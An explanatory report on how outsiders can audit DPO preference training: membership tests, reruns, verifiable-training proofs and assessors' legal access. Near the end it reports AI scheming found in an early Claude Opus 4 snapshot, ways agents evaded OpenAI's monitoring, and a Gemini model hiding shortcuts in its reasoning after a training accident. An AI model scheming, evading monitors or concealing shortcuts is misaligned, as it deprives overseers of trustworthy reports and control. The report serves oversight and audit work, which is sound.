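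Jebreel and colleagues also found an easy-to-calculate warning sign, the loss on unused data divided by the loss on training data. Across 41 set-ups, LiRA tended to work better when this ratio was higher, and much worse when it was below 2. An assessor with a developer's logs could calculate the same ratio from the DPO loss on training pairs and held-out pairs, although the cut-off of 2 may not apply to DPO.

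### Choosing comparable unused pairs

To estimate how often a test raises false alarms, an assessor needs pairs that the developer did not use but that resemble the candidates in their prompts, dates, annotators and response-writing models. If the two sets differ in any of these, the test may detect that difference rather than use in training.

For example, a model trained on the Olmo 3 pairs from two Qwen models might give a high score to any new pair from the same two Qwen models. If the assessor's unused pairs all came from other models, that new pair would look as if the developer had trained on it.

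Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe an outside auditor who accuses a company in court of using sensitive data. The company can undermine the accusation by showing that the test also flags unused examples that closely resemble used ones. This problem is likely with preference datasets because developers reuse prompts, as the Apertus project did with Olmo's. A positive result on the original pairs might then reflect only the shared prompts.

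The best comparison is between two random parts of a single collection, one used in training and one not. Yang and colleagues compared the pairs their training runs had sampled with pairs from the same pool that had not been sampled. A developer could let assessors make the same kind of comparison by setting aside a random part of each batch before training.

Even comparable pairs don't completely solve the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, point out that the relevant false alarm rate is the probability that a model trained without the disputed example would look as if it had been trained on it. Suppose this happens half the time for the disputed example, because of chance in training, but never for the unused examples. The assessor would estimate a false alarm rate of zero when the true rate was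 50%. Measuring the true rate directly would require retraining the developer's model many times without the disputed example.

A sound alternative has been proposed for data owners who plan ahead. An annotation vendor could write 1,000 versions of a preference pair that differ only in an invented reference number, deliver one at random, and keep the rest secret. If the model was not trained on the delivered version, the probability that it scores that version highest is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculation needs no retraining, but the choice must be random and must affect the model only through training on the delivered version. An assessor who arrives after training can use this test only if someone planted such examples beforehand. Detecting a watermark in the data or extracting long passages of it from the model can also provide sound evidence.

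### What a positive result means

Even if a test rarely flags unused pairs, many of the pairs it flags can be ones the developer never used if the developer used only a small share of the candidates. Suppose an assessor runs a test on 10,000 candidate pairs, and the test detects 50% of used pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones.

If the developer used 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs (10%), the test correctly flags 500 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so 500 of the 590 positive results (85%) are correct. If the developer used only 100 (1%), the test flags 50 used pairs and 99 unused ones, so 34% of positive results are correct.

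The table gives rough estimates of how many used pairs a test would detect at a 1% false alarm rate, which published AUROCs do not show. The estimates assume that the scores of used and unused pairs follow bell curves of equal width, though real scores may not.

| AUROC | Used pairs detected at 1% false alarms | Positive results that are right if 10% of candidates were used | Positive results that are right if 1% were used |
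|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 41% | 82% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 59% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 39% | 5% |

By this estimate, even PREMIA's best result on Mistral falls slightly short of the 50% detection rate in the example. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that an assessor can add to an existing test to limit the expected share of flagged examples that were not used in training.

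The test can be more useful for a whole batch of data, which is often what an audit is about. If a vendor suspects that a developer used 200 of its pairs, a test with the same error rates should flag about 100 of them if the developer used them all and about two if it used none. That difference is large enough to distinguish the two cases even though the test gets many individual pairs wrong. But the errors may not be independent, because every score comes from the same model and the pairs may share a style. The assessor should therefore also run the test on an equally large batch of comparable unused pairs.

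### Why a negative result does not prove exclusion

In the example with 10% of candidates used, the test misses 500 used pairs and clears 8,910 unused ones. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a pair was used only from 10% to about 5.3%. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) compares membership tests to the routine checks programmers run on software. Failing one is a clear warning, but passing doesn't rule out problems that a different test would find.

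A test can miss a pair that was used in training. The pair may have been easy to learn, as with the IMDB reviews, where the test had an AUROC of 0.50 on an OpenLLaMA model trained on the pairs. The developer may have trained the model only lightly, used RLHF, or run later training stages that erased the trace. It may also have paraphrased the responses, in which case the assessor would be testing the wrong text. A developer that claims to have left a dataset out therefore needs to support the claim with its training records or a proof of how it trained the model.

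### Privacy protection also removes the trace

Preference labels can reveal annotators' political or moral views, so developers have good reason to prevent outsiders from identifying individual pairs. The strongest protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes it as a rigorous defence against membership tests for this reason. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models, it requires:

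P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If S contains the models for which a membership test gives a positive result, the formula also limits the test:

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false alarm rate + δ

When ε is 1, and ignoring δ, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most 2.7% of the pairs used in training. If the developer used 10% of the candidates, a positive result would be right at most 23% of the time. When ε is 4, the detection limit rises to 55%, so a fairly good test is possible. Gao and Yang found that training with an ε of 4 lowered the AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.70 for Qwen3 4B, and from 0.70 to 0.62 for Llama 3 8B.

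The usual way to provide this protection is to cap each example's effect on an update and add random noise. With DPO, this can reduce accuracy and slow training. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF with an ε of 16, it ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

Their own method, PrivDPO, protects only the label, because it assumes outsiders may already know the prompt and both responses. With ε set to 1, the same model ranked 63.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% after ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary DPO. At that setting, an observer who started out 50% sure which response an annotator preferred could become at most 73% sure from a single pass of training. An assessor might still find evidence that the developer used the text, but could not reliably confirm any individual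 label.

Developers can also remove the trace by training on substitutes. Gao and Yang's method learns general preferences from the private pairs, then uses those preferences to label new responses to public prompts. The chat model trains only on these synthetic pairs. When Gao and Yang tested for the original pairs, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.51. It was just as low without the privacy noise, so replacing the pairs was enough to defeat the test. A developer could therefore benefit from a dataset it had no right to use, and a membership test on the original pairs would probably find nothing.

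Differential privacy limits the detection of whole batches less than the detection of single pairs. If the guarantee covers each pair separately, the ε for a batch is the ε per pair times the number of pairs. With an ε of 0.5 per pair, the total for ten pairs is 5, and the formula no longer limits detection at a 1% false alarm rate. A vendor could then, in principle, detect the use of its batch even though nobody could identify a single pair. If the guarantee covers everything one annotator contributed, that person's pairs stay protected as a group, and only a test across many annotators could succeed.

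## Repeating and verifying a training run

A membership test gives only probabilistic evidence about whether a developer used particular preference pairs. Repeating the training run checks the developer's whole account of the training. If training the starting checkpoint with the stated data and settings produces exactly the released weights, there is little reason to doubt the account. If it produces different weights, the developer may have misreported something, forgotten a setting, or used different hardware.

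### What a rerun needs

| What the assessor needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The model begins with different habits and may keep them |
| Reference checkpoint, if it differs from the starting one | Every log-ratio in the loss has the wrong baseline |
| The exact pairs, in training order | Each update depends on the ones before it, so a new order leads to different weights |
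| Chat template and tokenizer configuration | The same words become different tokens |
| Loss formula and β | The pull towards the reference model is too strong or too weak |
| Learning rate and schedule, batch size, number of passes | The updates differ in size or number |
| Full fine-tuning or LoRA, with the LoRA settings | Training changes a different set of weights |
| Random seed | The data order changes, and so do a LoRA add-on's initial weights |
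| Software versions, type and number of GPUs | Small rounding differences build up |

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reports most of this list for its DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The run started from the public supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and made one pass through Dolci-Instruct-DPO on eight GPUs, with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 5. That β is ambiguous without the exact loss, because the original DPO loss sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens, while some versions average them. If both responses are 200 tokens long, a β of 5 with averaging has the same effect as a β of 0.025 without it.

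The effect of the starting checkpoint is measurable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes training models on survey answers from Democrats and Republicans in varying proportions, then scoring from 0 to 1 how often the models sided with the Democrats. After supervised fine-tuning, models that had started from a pretrained checkpoint differed by only 0.02 on average from those that had started from a chat-tuned one. The gap was larger after DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the data was Republican. Full fine-tuning also exaggerated imbalances in the data more than LoRA did, even though the researchers had cut its learning rate to a tenth.

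Formatting also affects results. The mismatched tokenizer configuration harmed Apertus 1.5's performance in mathematics. In the survey experiments, switching the answer labels from numbers to letters only at test time shrank the measured effect of the training data by up to 0.60.

A summary of a training run can easily leave out the number of passes over the data. The best recipe for *Zephyr* (2023), an early open chat model, was one pass of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of DPO. Someone who knew the data and β but assumed a single pass of DPO would have trained a different model.

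### Three standards of success

#### Identical weights

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently.

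In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on any machine. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) show the difference in practice in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical models, but runs on three different types produced different models, even with the same seed, software and data order.

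Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, produced identical DPO models by accident. The code never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with three different seeds all scored exactly 51.18% on a test of school mathematics. The seed would have affected only the shuffling, because each run fully fine-tuned a pretrained model.

#### Weights within a tolerance

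If exact repetition is impossible, an assessor can ask whether the weights are close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that compares the error with the distance the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / [ ½ · ( ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ) ]

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W is the developer's result, Ŵ is the rerun's result, and the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 2.0 and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 0.05. If the developer had skipped training and released the starting weights, the error would be 2, the highest possible value.

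Dividing by the distance the weights moved in training is essential for DPO, which may barely change them. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) excludes two public checkpoints labelled DPO from its averages because one had hardly changed in the matrices examined and the other matched its starting model to four decimal places. A test based only on the raw distance between weights could pass a model that had no preference training.

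#### The same behaviour

The loosest standard is that the rerun behaves like the original, within the range that chance produces. To apply it, the assessor needs to know how much results vary between seeds. The published figures for direct methods are mostly small:

- After fixing the seed fault, Li found a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points over three DPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It was 0.22 for IPO, 1.77 for KTO and 1.78 for SimPO.
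- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds.
- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that DPO improved a 4-billion-parameter model's main score by 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 over five seeds.

Estimates from so few runs are rough. Another experiment in Li's paper, with five seeds, gives a standard deviation of 2.27 points for DPO at the same model size, and two DPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.45% and 12.43%. If the standard deviation is 0.61 points, two runs will rarely differ by more than 1.7 points by chance, but if it is 2.27, chance could easily explain a gap of 6 points. An assessor should therefore repeat the run several times and not rely on a spread measured on another model.

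The assessor also has to decide which behaviour to compare. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 68.7% ± 0.5, but their average response length varied by more than 1,000 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues note that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers to individual questions.

Testing can add to the differences between the original model and the one from the rerun. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation altered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine points without any retraining. Assessors should therefore test both models on the same machine with the same settings.

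### What reruns of open recipes have matched

Outside teams have shown that they can run open recipes, but there is little published evidence on how closely the results match the official models. *WildTrace* retrained the DPO stage of Olmo 3 to get a model whose training data was known for certain, not to check the Allen Institute's account. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a longer rerun for a similar purpose, which took the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through the last part of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two stages of reinforcement learning. The rerun could resume pretraining partway through with the published configuration because the Allen Institute had released the optimiser's state along with the weights.

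The official checkpoints from before and after DPO are public for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so anyone who repeats that stage can measure the error directly. Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 but deliberately replaced the responses, so their run cannot be used to measure this error.

The clearest failure to reproduce a result involves a model whose training details are private. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity. After DPO on 5,000 of Olmo's public pairs, the pretrained Gemma 3 27B scored at most 4.6%, while Google's official chat version scored 38.2%. The researchers suspect that Google used further training stages or data that they could not replicate. They also used LoRA and only a small sample of pairs, so the failure doesn't show what was missing.

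### Is DPO easier to repeat than reinforcement learning?

DPO has few sources of randomness because it uses a fixed dataset and a single loss. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so if rounding changes one token, the rest of the response may change, along with its score and the next update. Reinforcement learning also often uses separate software to sample responses and to train the model, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities the two calculate.

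Li's experiments support this argument only in part. DPO runs were identical when the data order stayed fixed, while three reinforcement learning runs in the same codebase scored 57.47%, 57.92% and 58.61%. But when the order changed, DPO's scores varied about as much as reinforcement learning's, with standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.57 points.

The survey experiments favour DPO more clearly. The table gives the score's typical standard deviation across three seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning.

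| Model | Then DPO | Then GRPO | Then DPO, then GRPO | Then GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.076 |

For two of the three models, the spread was much larger when DPO came after GRPO than when it came straight after supervised fine-tuning, probably because each repetition of the sequence started DPO from a different model. An assessor who starts from the developer's saved checkpoint avoids that variation.

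Developers can also make reinforcement learning exactly repeatable, but this slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in sampling to batch size, because a server rounds differently depending on how many requests it handles at once. The lab's correction gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team cut the throughput loss to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Exact repetition can slow DPO too. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention, a central calculation in these models, deterministic can lower training throughput by up to 37.9%.

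Iterative and online DPO lose most of the advantage of a fixed dataset, because they too train on responses generated during the run. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) treats online DPO runs as random, so it reports results for several seeds and provides the judge's exact prompts. A developer can recover part of the advantage by saving every response and label, which lets an assessor replay the updates as if the dataset had been fixed. But the replay shows only that training on those pairs produces those weights. To confirm that the model wrote the responses and the judge chose between them, the assessor also has to repeat the sampling and judging.

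### Proving a run without publishing it

#### Committed data and spot checks

A developer that keeps its data private can still commit to it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. Choi and colleagues build a protocol on this:

1. The developer hashes every training example and calculates the random seed from the hashes. The seed sets the order of the data, so altering one example afterwards would imply a completely different order.
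2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. A verifier, who promises confidentiality, receives the data, code and checkpoints. For each segment of the run, the verifier checks whether the model fits a sample of that segment's data unusually well just after training on it.
4. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments and compares the weights.

The new tests in step 3 can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. They exposed transcripts that joined two different runs together, checkpoints that nobody had trained, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out. They cannot detect undisclosed extra data. Retraining can reveal it only if the verifier picks a segment where it was added, so a modest addition to a few segments may go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this limitation, their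 method can't yet find an inserted backdoor.

The main experiments pretrained GPT-2, and the signs of memorisation appeared weaker near the end, when the learning rate was low. DPO uses very low learning rates throughout, so step 3 needs testing on DPO before an assessor relies on it. The protocol excludes online training because nobody knows the data in advance. It extends to training on a series of datasets, each fixed before use and given a new seed, which includes iterative DPO with large rounds.

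*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the method of replaying training segments from saved checkpoints. The verifier has to tolerate small differences caused by hardware, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents false proofs that exploit this tolerance. The original scheme also saved effort by checking the largest updates first, which let a dishonest trainer steer the verifier towards harmless ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the scheme provably robust without a better theory of how deep learning works.

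Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, address both weaknesses by requiring an exact match, which removes the tolerance, and by drawing part of the sample at random after the developer has sealed its records. They reproduced 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For an exact match, each checkpoint must include the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

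The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps are false. If the assessor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking a false one is 5% when there is one and 41% when there are ten. To have a 90% chance, the assessor would have to pick 180 steps if one is false and about 41 if ten are. Replaying from an earlier checkpoint also covers the steps in between, so the actual chance can be higher.

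Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of detecting cheating by concentrating their checks on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the trainer skipped updates without leaving unusual values. They set the number of checks using their knowledge of the attacks, which a real assessor wouldn't have.

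Spot checks are most useful when a full rerun is too expensive, but DPO is often cheap. Li's roughly 240 post-training runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705, or about $3 each. Those runs used small datasets, and a DPO stage like Olmo 3's costs more. Even so, an assessor with the full records may find repeating the whole stage simpler than designing a sampling scheme.

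#### Controlling hardware differences

An assessor may not have the developer's type of GPU, and different GPUs can round the same calculation differently. Srivastava and colleagues solve this by having the developer calculate with extra precision, round each intermediate result, and record the direction of rounding wherever another GPU might round the other way. The assessor follows the record and gets identical weights. If a checkpoint still differs, the two sides use a binary search over checkpoint hashes to find the first one that disagrees, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

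Donaghy and colleagues instead fix the order of every calculation, so that ordinary computers can repeat any step of a run made on a large cluster. They published the pretraining data, hashes for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they invite many volunteers to check a few steps each. Their fixed-order software library is proprietary, so the scheme still relies on one company's code.

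#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it, so the verifier needs neither the data nor the weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such proofs to verify all three parts of a LoRA update: running the model, working out how each weight should change, and applying the changes. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can combine the proofs of separate steps into one certificate for a whole run.

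Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider a straightforward proof of every step of training a large language model impractical, so their method proves a claim about the finished checkpoint instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could support a claim about the model's behaviour, but a model trained on entirely different preference pairs could pass the same test.

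| Approach | Largest language model shown | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of sampled steps (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters, LoRA | Depends on the number of steps replayed |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the developer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Fixed order of calculation (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion, pretraining | About 5 times the usual cost |
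| Proof of every update (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, LoRA | Grows with the number of updates |
| Proof about the final checkpoint (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each update of a small image model. Even at two minutes per proof, a run of 1,000 updates would need about 33 hours, which may be tolerable for a short LoRA run. A DPO proof would need more work per example than one for ordinary fine-tuning, because it has to cover two responses under both the trained model and the reference model.

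Even a perfect proof verifies only that the training calculation was done correctly. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the developer openly committed to from the scope of their method, because a model trained on it would pass every check.

### Why the checkpoint after DPO matters

When reinforcement learning or another stage follows DPO, an assessor can't check a rerun of DPO alone against the released weights. The assessor would have to repeat the later stages too, and variation from those stages could hide an error in the DPO stage. In the survey experiments, adding GRPO after DPO raised the spread for all three models and tripled it for OLMo 2. An assessor who has a checkpoint from directly after DPO can compare the rerun with that checkpoint and ignore the later stages.

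The checkpoint from directly before DPO is just as important and can be harder to recreate. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took a weighted average of two models fine-tuned at different learning rates. Anyone without the merged checkpoint would have to repeat both runs and know the weights used in the average.

Saving these checkpoints takes little storage. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. A developer that doesn't want to release the checkpoints can publish their hashes on the day each stage ends, so that an assessor who later gets access can confirm that the files haven't changed.

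## What assessors are allowed to see

An assessor can repeat a DPO run only with the developer's data, settings and checkpoints, and few developers have to share these. Transparency laws mostly require developers to describe their training. Audit laws are newer and leave auditors and developers to work out which records an audit needs. None of the laws, codes and policies below gives an outside assessor an express right to preference pairs, annotator instructions, training logs or intermediate checkpoints.

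### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the origin, selection, cleaning and size of the data. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, the developer must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. A regulator could learn from this documentation that a developer ran DPO on 250,000 pairs labelled by an AI judge, but couldn't use it to check any of the labels.

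The public gets a summary of the training content, based on a template the Commission published in July 2025. The template covers both pretraining and post-training data, but it sorts the data by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. A reader might learn that a developer trained on text from a named model, but not that the model wrote only the rejected responses.

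The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to give outside evaluators access to the most capable version of a model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. Both versions are trained models. The one with the fewest safeguards can stand in only roughly for a checkpoint from before safety training, because the developer may have made it by training the safeguards away afterwards.

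The Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API (a programming interface) or other technical means, including source code. The Act's timetable gave it enforcement powers over these models from August 2026. An outside assessor could get this level of access in Europe only as an expert appointed by the Commission.

### California's dataset summaries

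Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they trained on, including those for fine-tuning. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data. For labelled data, the developer must state the types of label.

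An accurate summary of the 20,000 invented comparisons on questions like the landlord's would give their number and the labels "chosen" and "rejected". It could leave out that the instructions changed partway through, reversing which kind of answer was labeled "chosen".

### Audits under state law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), those laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

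From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, which could include preference data, though the Act doesn't name it.

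Whether an auditor's access includes preference data depends on the developer's own safety framework, because the audit tests compliance with the section of the Act that governs those frameworks. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, meaning certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a framework relies on preference training to make a model refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor has a good argument for seeing the pairs that taught it to refuse. The argument is much weaker for pairs meant to make a model more honest or less sycophantic, since few developers would list sycophancy as a catastrophic risk.

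The developer may also require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still read a few hundred pairs under those conditions. But the auditor could compute log-ratios or repeat part of the run only if the developer supplied the computers and allowed code to be run on them.

Even a cooperative developer may no longer have the files an auditor needs. The Act requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but sets no retention period for preference data, logs or checkpoints. A developer could delete the checkpoint from before DPO in 2027 and be unable to provide it to an auditor in 2028.

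The state and the public see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The drafters expected that the state might sometimes obtain an unredacted copy, since they exempted such copies and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests.

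The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and "the nature of the information reviewed". Unless the developer redacts that passage, readers will be able to tell whether the auditor looked at the preference data.

Other states are still deciding who may act as an auditor. California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that working groups will write the standards under SB 813, and that AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and under a draft federal bill the national government would license auditors. Access to preference records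 in California may well depend on what the working groups decide.

The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's powers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audits could also be too narrow in how they cover preference data.

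### The White House accord and the UK roadmap

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

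The first layer includes monitoring a model's alignment during training, so an auditor would have reason to ask for training logs. But the developer could refuse, because the accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, though Trump called it "morally binding".

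The federal government has a separate arrangement. Under an executive order of June 2026, it can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, as Newsday (2026) reports. Outsiders can't tell what the developers hand over. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President to publish the framework for these reviews.

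Britain has tried to build up a market for assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but says third-party firms are a relatively small part of it and face numerous barriers. The roadmap, a policy paper from a government that has since left office, gives those firms no legal right to a developer's records.

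The table separates what each measure provides to regulators, assessors and the public.

| Measure | Regulator | Outside assessor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request; can evaluate the model itself | Access only if the Commission appoints the assessor | Summary of training content |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Fuller documentation and safety reports | Versions of the trained model, with its reasoning | Little beyond summaries |
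| California AB 2013 | Nothing beyond the public summary | Nothing beyond the public summary | High-level summary of datasets |
| Illinois audit law (audits from 2028) | Redacted audit report | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Redacted report and a summary |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No duty to report | Whatever the developer agrees to | No duty to publish |
| UK roadmap (policy paper) | No new powers | No right of access | No duty to publish |

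### What evaluators have received

Assessors' access has depended on what each developer offered. In 2025, Anthropic let Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, query an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that snapshot, and Anthropic trained the model further before release. Tests of the finished model alone would have missed this, so querying an earlier checkpoint can be useful even without access to its training data.

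The same year, the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR could read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users couldn't, and OpenAI answered a list of questions, including whether training might have made that reasoning misleading. The answers helped METR interpret its tests, but METR had to take them on trust, without the training records that would have let it check them.

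Outside assessors gained deeper access in 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. Nobody could have discovered this gap in training oversight by querying a released model. The exercise shows that a leading developer can give outsiders access to sensitive systems, but it covered monitoring, and an audit of preference data would need different records.

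Public disclosure has not made up for the lack of access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the questions had become more demanding. Some questions cover data that people produce specially for training, including the instructions those people received. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

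#### An accident known from the developer's report

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It also openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which on its own might have looked like an improvement.

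An assessor with query access might have noticed that the model hid some of its shortcuts. To learn why, the assessor would have needed the training code, or logs showing which text the penalty applied to. Checkpoints from before and after the change would have helped the assessor work out when it happened.

Outsiders know about this accident because Google noticed it and chose to publish it. Google deserves credit for that, but outsiders can't learn from voluntary reports how many similar accidents other developers have missed or kept quiet about. The penalty was not part of a DPO run, but a mistake in a DPO configuration could be just as hard to see from outside. One example is the tokenizer mismatch in Apertus 1.5, which also became public through the developer's own report.

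### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, in which Casper and colleagues set out their three levels of access, makes the fullest argument against relying on queries. It has several steps:

- The number of possible prompts is so large that tests cover almost none of them. Good results on the tested prompts don't establish a general rule about the rest.
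- Queries reach the whole system at once, so an assessor can't separate the model from filters placed around it. A filter may block an answer that the model itself would give.
- Results can mislead. A model may pass a test because its developer trained it on similar questions, and the explanations it gives for its answers may not reflect how it produced them.
- When a test does find a fault, the responses say little about its cause or how to repair it.

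Weight access helps with the first three. An assessor can use the model's internal calculations to find harmful prompts far more efficiently than by trial and error, examine its activations, or briefly fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The fourth often needs records. For example, if a model refuses too many harmless requests, the cause might be a mislabelled batch of pairs, likelihood displacement or a later stage of reinforcement learning, and each needs a different fix.

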